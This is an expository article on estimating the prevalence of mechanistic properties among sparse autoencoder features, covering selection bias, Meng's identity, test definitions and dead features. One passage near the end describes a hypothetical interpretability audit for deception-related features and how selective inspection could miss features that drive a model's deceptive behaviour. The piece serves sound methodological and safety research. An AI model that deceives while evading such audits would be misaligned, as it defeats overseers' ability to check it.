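# Estimating how common a mechanistic property is among a model's features

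## Features, dictionaries and the difference between "exists" and "is common"

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, including which internal parts carry which information and how the rest of the network uses it. Much of the recent work splits a model's internal activity into thousands or millions of components, which researchers call features, and then examines a few of them closely. One feature responds to Arabic script, for example, and another to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. These examples show that a model has features of a certain kind, but not what share of its features are of that kind. Estimating that share requires methods that are common in ecology and epidemiology but still unusual in interpretability.

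### From activations to a dictionary

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer it holds a vector for every token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers known as activations. A single position in this list, called a neuron, is a poor unit to study because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. The directions can outnumber the neurons without much interference if only a few concepts are present at any one point in a text.

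A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that looks for such directions. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a strength for each of $F$ features:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or on at some positive strength. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of feature directions $d_i$ plus a constant:

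$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small, on average over a large body of text:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on total feature strength, which pushes most features to zero on any given token, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy training gives up for that sparsity. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, training could lower the penalty with no gain in sparsity by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this version. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes several others, such as the top-k SAE, which keeps the $k$ strongest features on each token and sets the rest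 to zero.

An SAE's dictionary is the full set of features it has learned. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and focused mostly on a dictionary with 4,096 features. Templeton and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, later trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. These are too large for anyone to read through. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

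A feature is one unit of a dictionary, consisting of a direction and a strength on each token. Researchers also use the word for something they suppose the model itself has, whether or not any SAE has found it. "Underlying feature" is a clearer name for this second meaning, because the two may not match. When directions overlap enough, several different sparse combinations can rebuild the same vector, so Barez and colleagues advise researchers to treat SAE features as one approximate decomposition and not as the true features.

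### How researchers examine a feature

Features come out of training without labels, so the usual first step is to read the text on which a feature is active. In the 4,096-feature dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found a feature that seemed to respond to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which this feature was active. That share rose from 25 per cent where the feature was barely active to 98 per cent where its activation exceeded 5. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples would therefore think the feature was more specific to Arabic script than it is.

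For large dictionaries, researchers use language models to interpret the features, a practice known as automated interpretation. One model describes a feature from text that activates it. A second model uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other text, and the score measures how accurate those predictions are. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compares several forms of this prediction. In simulation, the second model estimates the feature's activation strength for every token; in detection, it sorts whole passages into activating and non-activating ones; and in fuzzing, it judges whether marked tokens fit the description.

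These scores are convenient but fairly noisy. On the small model Pythia-160M, van der Ben and colleagues found that the random draw of example texts alone accounted for 59 per cent of the variance in simulation scores, against less than 7 per cent for the design of the SAE. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored fuzzing runs for 500 random features of GPT-2. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the description. (The runs do not record which tokens were marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the pipeline's code.) A high score is evidence, but not proof, that a feature matches its description.

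Reading text is an observational method, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) distinguishes from methods that intervene. The two most important interventions for features are ablation and steering. Ablation subtracts a feature's contribution, $f_i(x)\,d_i$, from the activations and runs the later layers on what remains. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens, and the only predictions that improved were of punctuation shared with other scripts. Steering sets a feature to a chosen strength. Templeton and colleagues held a Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed activation, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

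Evidence from interventions is especially valuable because an SAE of this type trains only on activations, not on what later layers do with them. A feature could therefore capture a regularity in the text that the model never uses. This is much less likely if ablating the feature changes the output as its description suggests.

### Mechanistic properties

A mechanistic property is a yes-or-no statement about how a feature works. It can concern what turns the feature on ("responds to a single concept"), what the feature does ("changes the output when removed"), or how much the feature depends on the chance details of one training run ("recurs when the dictionary is retrained"). Each of these needs a threshold before it has a yes-or-no answer. The Arabic feature responds to a single concept if the threshold is 80 per cent of active tokens, but not if it is 90 per cent, unless weak activations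 are excluded.

A feature that has one of these properties does not reliably have the others, so a quick test for one cannot safely stand in for the rest. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and it assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method based on activations selected 39 features as relevant to the task and ranked them. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after the fact to illustrate their point, so by itself it shows only that evidence from activations and evidence from ablation can disagree. Their wider results suggest that such disagreement is routine. Across four pairings of model and SAE, predictions from a probe fitted to activations matched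 the direction of an ablation's effect in 17 to 35 per cent of cases, while predictions from the model's own gradients matched it in 91 to 97 per cent.

Even "changes the output when removed" covers more than one property. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ablated each feature in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the model's output scores. Few features pushed the output in a consistent direction, so a feature can matter in every context and still have a different effect in each. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that an ablation shows that behaviour depends on a component but not what the component does, since several explanations may fit the same effect.

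Recurrence has the same difficulty. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if the cosine between its direction and that of some feature there was at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions). The average feature recurred in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but few individual features were close to that average. Many recurred almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did.

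Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, applied a stricter standard to SAEs trained on image models. Li paired features across seeds by direction and tested whether ablating a feature's partner changed the model's output in nearly the same way as ablating the feature itself. Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pairs passed in a control where the second SAE had random directions. Anyone who reports that "most features recur" should state which of these standards they used.

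### One good example, and any number of them

Suppose the property and its threshold are settled. Number the features in some stated population from 1 to $N$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ has the property and 0 if it lacks it. An existence claim states that at least one $y_i$ equals 1. A prevalence claim is about the share

$$\pi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

One genuine example proves that a feature with the property exists, however the researcher found it. Looking for the clearest case is good practice because a clear case is easier to verify. The researcher can also test a single feature in five ways, which is rarely possible for thousands of features.

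For the prevalence claim, $k$ chosen examples prove only that $\pi$ is at least $k/N$. Four verified features in a dictionary of 4,096 put the share at 0.1 per cent or more, and a thousand in a dictionary of 34 million put it at 0.003 per cent or more. Each further example raises this lower bound by $1/N$ but doesn't lower the upper bound, so unless the entire dictionary is checked, the true share could still be almost anything up to 100 per cent. A chosen example can refute the claim that no features have the property, and a counterexample can refute the claim that all do, but chosen examples are close to useless for estimating shares in between, where nearly every interesting answer lies.

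The first results in *Towards Monosemanticity* concern four features, which respond to Arabic script, DNA sequences, base64 strings (a way of writing binary data as text) and Hebrew. For each, Bricken and colleagues argue that the feature is active almost only in its context, that it is active in most of that context, that its effects on the output fit that context, that it is not simply a neuron, and that a similar feature appears in a dictionary trained on a second model. The activations of the Arabic feature, for instance, have a correlation of 0.91 with those of its counterpart in the second model. Bricken and colleagues call this part of the work an "existence proof" and say they "cherry-picked" the four features to be easier to analyse. All four contexts have a recognisable character set, so a short formula is enough to test whether a piece of text belongs, whereas no such formula exists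 for text about fantasy games, for example.

Choosing the four for that reason strengthens the proof that such features exist but makes the four less representative. A context that a formula can capture has clear boundaries, and a feature for such a context is plausibly more likely than most to look as though it responds to one thing. Bricken and colleagues do not generalise from the four. They open their next section by asking "how broadly this holds outside of those cherry-picked features", and answer with automated scores, and ratings from a blinded human annotator, which favoured features over neurons. Templeton and colleagues also show existence first. They present the Golden Gate Bridge feature and three others "just to demonstrate that interpretable features exist", note that the four are not representative, and use a random selection for the general comparison. Readers have not always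 been as careful, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature is much better known than the random selection.

The problem of generalising from a single case also arises across models. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what a finding about one model lets us conclude about others, and borrows a distinction from the social sciences between describing an individual case and drawing general conclusions from a sample. Trott discusses attention heads and circuits, but the same reasoning applies to dictionary features. The share of features with a given property in one dictionary describes that dictionary, and extending it to another model requires a separate argument.

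When a publication does report a share, such as 70 per cent of features responding to a single concept, the figure can mislead for four reasons. The researchers may have chosen features in a way that favoured those with the property. The population may not be the one the reader has in mind. Including features that never activate in the denominator, for example, gives a lower percentage for the same count. The test may pass features that lack the property or fail features that have it, as Chen's results suggest an automated score easily could. Finally, the dictionary may lack some of the model's underlying features. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary.

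## How examples get selected, and how far selection distorts a share

A researcher can describe every selected feature accurately and still leave readers with a badly wrong idea of how common a property is. The size of the error depends on how strongly the selection method favours features with that property.

### Routes into a paper

Large dictionaries are too long to read through, so one shortcut is to have a language model label every feature and then search the labels for a word such as "deception". This search favours concepts that the researcher already had in mind and that have an ordinary name. It is less likely to find features that respond to several unrelated things, because labels are short. The prompt in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, specifies one sentence. The search also misses mislabelled features, and *DECODE* (2026), a paper about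 diagnosing faults in automated interpretation, describes labelling models as prone to unfaithful explanations.

Another shortcut is to rank features by a score and look only at the top. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks features by their average activation on the 50 image patches where each activates most strongly, and keeps the top 100. This favours features that reach high activations, which are not necessarily the important ones. Unless training fixes the length of the feature directions, a feature with a short direction needs a higher activation to contribute the same amount to the reconstruction.

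Ranking features by attribution (an estimate of how much each one affects a given output) or by measured ablation damage favours those that matter on the researcher's own prompts. Selecting features this way almost guarantees that a high share of them will change the output when removed. Ranking by activation can also select quite different features from ranking by ablation, as Guo and colleagues' Turkish example showed.

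The choice of score also affects which kinds of concept rank highest. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) compares rules for deciding which features may be active during training. These rules shape the dictionary itself rather than a researcher's shortlist, but the top features still differ in kind. A rule that keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens produced the highest automated interpretation scores (0.887), although one of its ten best features had the label "legal terminology, prostaglandins, sociodemographic factors". The ten best under a rule based on entropy ranged from the word fragment "St" to the idea of change. Under random selection, they were mostly brackets and connectives. Each list covers only the ten best features, so it doesn't show what is typical of the dictionary.

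Browsing selects examples without an explicit rule. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) studied a relative of the SAE whose features are quadratic functions of the activations, and looked for groups of features that together trace curved shapes. Their opening figure shows four results, including a circle for the first digits of a year. To choose them, they scored groups of features numerically, inspected about 50 candidates and "picked the most interesting ones". In an appendix, they call the figure cherry-picked, say the filtering took about an hour, and show the first four features for comparison. Those four are plainer. One responds to "if", another to "at the", and a third combines words like "global" with words like "believe", probably for no deeper reason.

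This is a good example of disclosure, but the results still need careful reading. Roughly half of the 50 candidates had some curved structure. That share can't be applied to the whole dictionary, because the numerical score had already favoured groups likely to have such structure. The first four features are as good as an arbitrary draw only if their order carries no information. That is probably true of the variant in which Dooms and Gauderis searched for curved shapes. They also trained variants that sort features by importance, and in those the first few features would be unusually dense, meaning active on far more tokens than most.

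However researchers first narrow down the examples, they usually make the final selection from those that are easy to explain. After ranking features by activation, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* selects eight for ablation because they are "visually interpretable" and cover a range of cues, such as landing gear, cockpits and biplane struts. It then ablates each feature only on the 50 patches where that feature is strongest. The results therefore cover only the most interpretable of the top-ranked features, on the patches that activate them most, and are a poor guide to the effect of ablating other features in the dictionary.

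### The odds formula

A little algebra shows how much these preferences matter. Suppose that a feature with the property has a chance $s_1$ of reaching the paper, that a feature without it has a chance $s_0$, and that $r = s_1/s_0$. If a share $\pi$ of the population has the property, then the chosen set contains features with and without it in the proportion $\pi s_1$ to $(1-\pi)s_0$, apart from chance variation. Writing $p$ for the share among the chosen features,

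$$\frac{p}{1-p} = r \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If a researcher is $r$ times as likely to pick a feature that has the property as one that doesn't, the odds in the chosen set are $r$ times the true odds. For example, if 2 per cent of a dictionary's 65,536 features (1,311) have the property and $r$ is 20, a researcher who picks 500 features will end up with about 145 that have it and 355 that don't, an apparent share of 29 per cent.

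| True share | Apparent share, $r=5$ | Apparent share, $r=20$ | Apparent share, $r=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 29% | 67% |
| 10% | 36% | 69% | 92% |
| 50% | 83% | 95% | 99% |

The ratio of 20 is illustrative, but it doesn't require an extreme preference, because ratios multiply when selection happens in stages. If a ranking is five times as likely to keep features with the property as those without it, and the researcher is then four times as likely to pick them from the shortlist, the overall ratio is 20. The ratio can also be below 1. For example, someone who collects features with a clear single meaning will understate the share that respond to several things.

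The number of chosen features does not appear in the formula. A researcher with the same preference who picks 5,000 features instead of 500 will get about the same wrong answer, at least while the picks remain a small part of the dictionary.

A reader who knew $r$ could use the formula to calculate the true share from the observed one. If 45 of 50 chosen features (90 per cent) pass a test, the true share is 90 per cent if $r$ is 1, 31 per cent if $r$ is 20 and 8 per cent if $r$ is 100. Since papers don't report $r$, and their authors have no easy way to know it, the observed 90 per cent puts almost no limit on the true share.

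### Meng's identity

Survey statisticians have a second way to describe the same error, which is more useful when the chosen set is a large part of the population. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, wrote it as the product of three terms. Let $R_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is in the chosen set and 0 if it is not, and let $f = n/N$ be the fraction chosen. The share among the chosen features is the average of $R_i y_i$ over the whole population, divided by $f$. Subtracting $\pi$ leaves the covariance of $R$ and $y$ divided by $f$. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, so

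$$p - \pi = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between being in the chosen set and having the property, and $\sigma = \sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}$ is the standard deviation of the property. The identity is exact for any set, however the researcher chose it. It requires only that the recorded values of $y_i$ are correct, so it does not account for errors in the test.

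Suppose that a researcher chooses 500 features from 65,536 and that $\rho$ is 0.05. The middle term is $\sqrt{65{,}036/500}$, or about 11.4, so the error is $0.57\sigma$. If the true share is 50 per cent, the chosen set will show 78.5 per cent. A random sample of $m$ features has a typical error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, and setting the two errors equal gives the size of the random sample that would do as well:

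$$m \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2} = 0.0077 \times 400 \approx 3$$

The 500 chosen features are worth about three random ones.

This result seems too extreme to be true partly because a correlation of 0.05, which would be negligible in most settings, isn't small here. If the true share is 50 per cent, even a set in which all 500 features have the property has a correlation of only 0.088. Meng gives the general limits for yes-or-no properties and advises checking any assumed correlation against them. In the odds formula, a correlation of 0.05 means that the researcher was about 3.7 times as likely to pick a feature with the property as one without it if the true share is 50 per cent, and about 5.4 times as likely if it is 2 per cent. Someone looking for good examples could easily have a preference that strong.

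For the same reason, the figure of 0.05 doesn't apply to a much larger dictionary. With 500 features selected out of 34 million and a true share of 50 per cent, the correlation can't exceed 0.004. When a few examples come from a huge dictionary, $r$ is easier to think about than the correlation.

The correlation is more helpful for large but incomplete collections. Suppose a researcher has usable labels for half of the 65,536 features, after dropping those the labelling model did not describe clearly. If $\rho$ is 0.05, these 32,768 features give an estimate about as accurate as one from 400 features chosen at random. Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election, where survey data suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. At that value, an estimate from 2.3 million people's answers is about as accurate as one from a random sample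 of 400.

Ordinary confidence intervals do not account for selection bias. In the example with 500 features, the 95 per cent interval around 78.5 per cent runs from about 75 to 82, but the true share is 50. Adding more features chosen in the same way would narrow the interval without moving it towards the true share. Meng calls this the big data paradox.

### Detecting selection afterwards

Researchers cannot estimate $\rho$ from the chosen features alone, because every chosen feature has $R_i = 1$ and a correlation can't be measured when $R$ doesn't vary. They need information about the population from another source. For election polls, the vote count provides it. *Big data, big problems* (2021) describes how Bradley and colleagues measured the correlation for surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, using official records of vaccine uptake as the truth. For features, researchers could use a random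 sample from the same dictionary, provided that they test it in the same way as the chosen set.

An early comparison of this kind comes from *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020). Participants saw images that strongly activate one unit of an image classifier and chose which of two new images would also activate it. Some units were hand-picked, mostly from an earlier paper's list of particularly interpretable units, and others were chosen at random. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not statistically significant with either natural images (p = 0.59) or synthetic ones (p = 0.18).

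This comparison doesn't show that hand-picking is harmless, because it rests on only ten participants and the task was easy. Borowski and colleagues deliberately drew the two new images from the extremes of activation, and accuracy with natural images was already 92 per cent overall, which left little room for hand-picked units to do better. Still, the result illustrates that a sample can be biased for one property and not for another. Units chosen for their attractive pictures may be typical in how well people can predict their activations. Similarly, a set of features chosen for clear meanings could badly overstate the share with a single meaning, yet give a nearly unbiased estimate of the share that recur across training runs.

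*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* applies a similar design to SAE features. For each SAE, it compares the 100 features whose ablation does the most damage with 100 active features chosen at random. Two language models describe the features in both groups, and each model tests the other's descriptions on separate text. Because both groups go through the same procedure, the gap between their scores measures how far selecting by damage shifts the result.

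Without such a comparison group, readers have difficulty telling whether examples were cherry-picked. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied this problem for explanations that state what would have had to differ for a model to decide otherwise, such as a higher income for a rejected loan applicant. Many of these counterfactual explanations are usually available for the same decision, so a provider can withhold the ones that would show the model relying on gender. Hinns and colleagues define an explanation as cherry-picked if another available one ranks higher by the provider's real criterion, and they examine whether an auditor could detect this.

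In the first example, the auditor has the provider's code, random seeds and stated criterion, and can recompute the best explanation for each person. The provider has secretly avoided explanations that change sex, relationship or marital status. Checking ten people exposes this when the stated criterion is closeness to the person's original record. When the criterion is the number of attributes changed, checking ten people finds no discrepancies, because the permitted explanations tie with the best ones, but checking 100 finds eight.

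Detection is harder when the auditor lacks the seeds. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, with and without the secret restriction, and in 25 pairs the restricted run changed fewer attributes on average. An auditor looking only at quality scores could not reliably identify the dishonest provider. Even an exact reproduction shows only that the stated procedure can produce the reported explanation. The provider may still have tried and discarded others.

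Much of Hinns and colleagues' reasoning applies to dictionary features, although they did not study them. Anyone with access to a dictionary can confirm that a published feature responds to bridges, but cannot tell from this how many features the researcher passed over. A researcher can also choose a ranking score after seeing which features each score puts at the top. Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing such choices in advance, for instance by declaring the random seeds before the run. A ranking score could be declared the same way.

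Features are easier to check in one respect, though, because a dictionary is a finite list, whereas the possible counterfactual explanations for a decision are usually too many to enumerate. If a paper's dictionary is public, sceptical readers can draw their own random sample and estimate the share directly, without having to prove that the researcher cherry-picked. They can't do this if a company keeps the model or the dictionary private. A random sample also helps less if the researcher trained several dictionaries and released the most attractive one, because the sample describes only the released dictionary.

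### What chosen examples are good for

Choosing examples is still useful, because somebody has to notice that a kind of feature exists before anyone can define it, set a threshold and count it. Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, defend this order of work with examples from older sciences. The discovery of cells was a qualitative result, and it took many decades to lead to tools such as counting white blood cells in cancer research. Choosing examples also takes little time. Dooms and Gauderis spent about an hour on theirs, and their circle of digits is enough to show that such shapes exist, whether they are common or rare. Selection becomes a problem when the examples that suggested a hypothesis are also used as evidence for how widely it holds.

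Selection is most dangerous when the claim is that a property is absent, because that claim covers the whole population. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical audit of a model after safety fine-tuning. The team examines the 1,000 SAE features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes causally to deception, and concludes that the model is safer. But features with harmless-looking descriptions can also influence deceptive behaviour, and the team never examined those.

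How much the audit establishes depends on $r$, which the team can't estimate from the audit's results alone. Suppose the dictionary has 65,536 features and the team's test makes no mistakes. If the 1,000 were a random sample, finding no deception-related features would mean, with 95 per cent confidence, that the whole dictionary has fewer than about 200. If the selection made such features 20 times as likely to be in the set, the limit would fall to about 10. If misleading labels made them a tenth as likely to be in the set, it would rise to about 1,900.

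Barez and colleagues advise researchers to state the fraction they examined and to word the claim to match. Their example is to report finding no deception circuit among the components with the top 10 per cent of attribution scores, rather than reporting that none exists. This wording is useful because it includes the selection rule, which matters as well as the fraction. The team examined 1.5 per cent of the dictionary in all three cases, but the upper limit ranged from about 10 features to about 1,900.

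## Stating the property and the population

To estimate the share of features that have a property, a researcher has to define what a feature must do to count as having it and which features make up the population. These two definitions specify the quantity being estimated, which statisticians call the estimand. Changing either definition can change the answer severalfold, even if the sample is perfectly random and the test never errs.

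### From a loose property to a test

Researchers have tested whether a feature "changes the output" in quite different ways. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature an output score. They listed the 20 tokens that the feature's direction promoted most when passed straight to the model's final layer. Then they gave the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and added a large amount of the feature. The score is roughly the gain in probability for whichever listed token ranks highest. They sampled 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and found that a cut-off of 0.01 removed about 60 per cent of features.

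*Look Before You Steer* (2026) also discards features below 0.01, but on a different scale. Its measure adds up the absolute changes in probability over all possible next tokens, then averages the total over a set of held-out prompts. A score of 0.01 means that, on average, half a percentage point of probability has moved from some tokens to others. A feature that makes "the" slightly less likely and "a" slightly more likely could pass this test and fail Arad and colleagues' test. Both tests are reasonable, but they won't necessarily give the same prevalence.

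A usable definition therefore specifies a measurement, a threshold, a set of inputs (the test battery) and a rule for converting the results into a yes or no. The inputs matter most for ablation, because removing a feature that is already inactive changes nothing. For example, a feature for Turkish will appear to have no effect on a battery of subtraction problems. Steering avoids this problem because a researcher can activate any feature in any context, but the effects of an artificially activated feature may differ from its effects on ordinary text.

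The decision rule must also cover features whose effects change sign between prompts and features that never reach the threshold within the range tested. If ablating a feature raises the probability of the right answer on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the rest, the average signed effect is zero, but the average size of the effect is not. In *Look Before You Steer*, between 2.7 and 46 per cent of features, depending on the model and layer, needed stronger steering than the strongest setting tried. The paper keeps these features in its rank correlations and leaves them out of its regressions, which is fine for those purposes. In a prevalence estimate, however, dropping 46 per cent of features as unresolved would raise a share of 27 per cent to 50 per cent.

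Researchers should fix all of this before they see the results. Otherwise they can move the threshold until the share looks right, perhaps without noticing. Guo and colleagues label each analysis as prespecified or post hoc, and count it as prespecified only if they had fixed its estimand and decision rule before computing its outcome. One of their prespecified criteria concerned the gap between the actual effect of ablating many features together and a linear prediction of that effect. They required interactions between features to account for most of this gap in at least three of four models. This held in only one model, and readers can tell that the criterion failed because the rule was already in place.

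Choosing a sensible threshold usually requires looking at some data, which is best kept separate from the data used for the estimate. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to choose features and fit their selection method, and a separate 1,755 prompts for nearly all their estimates. Researchers surveying features can do the same by setting the threshold on a small pilot set of features and excluding that set from the count. A threshold chosen in advance can still be wrong, so it also helps to report the share of features with the property at a few nearby thresholds.

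### Why activations do not settle a property about effects

A discovery score, such as a correlation, ranks features by how closely their activations go along with some behaviour. Guo and colleagues prove that such scores cannot, in general, determine what an intervention will do. When a property is defined by its effects, they are therefore not a reliable substitute for testing those effects, even though reading activations is faster.

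For example, suppose two numbers inside a model are always equal on natural text, and the output depends on only one of them. The recorded activations and outputs are the same whichever one it is, and more text of the same kind does not help because the two numbers are equal there too. Changing the first number while holding the second fixed does distinguish the two cases, since the output will change only if it depends on the first.

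Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and a set of prompts varies them in only some directions. Let $F(x)$ be the model's output for activation vector $x$, let $x_1$ be one of the observed vectors, and let $\zeta$ be a direction perpendicular to all the differences between observed vectors. Then the function

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_1)$$

gives the same output as $F$ on every observed vector. If an intervention adds $u$ to the activations, however, the two functions disagree about its effect by $\zeta \cdot u$. Whenever $u$ points even partly outside the observed directions, some choice of $\zeta$ makes this difference as large as one likes, positive or negative. The data alone therefore fix neither the size nor the sign of the effect. This holds for correlations, differences between group averages, probes and anything else that researchers compute only from activations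 and outputs.

The condition is easy to meet. Guo and colleagues compared prompts within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length, and no group in the evaluation data had more than eleven prompts. Eleven points span at most ten dimensions, and for the typical feature more than 99.9 per cent of the steering edit lay outside them. That figure is partly due to the small groups, since larger ones would span more dimensions. The theorem also allows for functions that no trained network would compute, so it doesn't prove that activation scores are useless in practice. Researchers who have the model can also go beyond recorded data by computing its gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to a small change in any direction.

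Guo and colleagues found that gradients matched the direction of an ablation's effect in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, and probes in only 17 to 35 per cent. They tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE at one layer, on tasks such as naming capitals and subtracting two-digit numbers. They ablated one feature at a time, from sets that an activation-based method had selected, and left out cases where the log-probability of the answer did not change.

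The probe's rates are worse than coin-flipping because it read only the last token of the prompt. Whenever the feature was inactive there, the probe predicted no change, and Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as a miss. A separate analysis compared the probe with the gradient-based estimate of the average effect on 756 pairings of a feature with a task. Both gave a non-negligible value for 331 pairings, which excludes the zero predictions. They agreed on the sign in 217 of those 331, or 66 per cent, but the probe typically overstated the effect by a factor of between 7.5 and 11. Letting the probe read the whole prompt removed nearly all the zero predictions, but the signs still disagreed in 16 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the type of probe.

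Gradients describe the effects of small changes, and Guo and colleagues found that the approximation failed for most features once steering reached five times a feature's highest activation. For ablation and mild steering, gradients are a good way to screen many features using little compute, with actual interventions on a subsample as a check.

Other researchers have found the same gap. Besides the output score, Arad and colleagues computed an input score, the share of a feature's most activating tokens that are among the 20 tokens its direction promotes. Few features scored high on both. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several methods and tasks, the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best set for steering.

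Claims about when a feature is active are not difficult to separate from claims about what it does. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on bugs in several programming languages but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. They treated this as evidence only about when the feature is active, and ran steering experiments to learn what it does. When they forced the feature on for correct code, Claude 3 Sonnet produced an error message that the code would not have caused. A survey likewise needs to report one share for features that respond to code errors and another for features that make the model act as if there were an error.

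### Dead features in the denominator

The simplest population is every position in the dictionary. The sampling frame, the list from which a researcher draws features, is then the list of index numbers. But some positions may hold dead features. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it did not activate on any token in a sample of 10 million. By this rule, about 2 per cent of features were dead in their dictionary of 1 million, 35 per cent in the one of 4 million, and 65 per cent in the one of 34 million, which left about 12 million live features in the largest dictionary.

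Suppose that 20 per cent of the alive features in a dictionary have some property and 35 per cent of all coordinates are dead. If dead features lack the property, the share of all coordinates that have it is $0.65 \times 0.20 = 0.13$, or 13 per cent. With 2 per cent dead, the share would be almost 20 per cent, and with 65 per cent dead, it would be 7 per cent. Someone comparing Anthropic's three dictionaries by this measure could conclude that the property becomes rarer as dictionaries grow, even if it were equally common among the alive features in all three.

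Anthropic's figures date from 2024, and training methods have improved since. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs from the Qwen Team, has a negligible number of dead features in almost every dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports at most 3 dead features out of 16,384 at its recorded checkpoints. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a training method that kept dead features to 7 per cent of a 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4. Without such measures, the share in large dictionaries can reach 90 per cent. *Aligned Training* (2026) finds that about 20 per cent of features are dead in standard SAEs with 4,096 features, and almost none are after a change to the training method.

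The share of dead features can still be high, though, and it can vary a lot for a single model. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, found no dead features in their main dictionaries for Qwen3-8B. In another comparison, 77 per cent of features were dead, and the share rose to 89 per cent when the dictionary was made three times as large. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on different models. Almost no features died on GPT-2, but 72 per cent did on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. On ESM3, a protein model, the share ranged from 20 to 80 per cent across layers.

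Simon and colleagues trace much of this to the average activation. If the average is large compared with the variation from token to token, any feature whose encoder weights point away from it starts out below zero on every input, and ReLU keeps it off. Subtracting the average before training cut the initial share of dead features on AlphaFold3 from 98 per cent to under 5 per cent. The number of dead features in a dictionary can therefore depend more on preprocessing than on the model, which is a good reason not to use all coordinates when the question is about the model.

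Researchers who count only alive features must choose how much text, and what kind, to use when deciding which features are dead. A feature that is active on one token in a billion has only about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 10 million tokens, so some apparently dead features are merely rare. A feature for Hebrew can also look dead on an English corpus. Even dead features may have the property being studied. Ablating one has no effect on text where it is inactive, but steering along its direction might change the output. For a property about steering, researchers therefore have to test dead features or exclude them explicitly.

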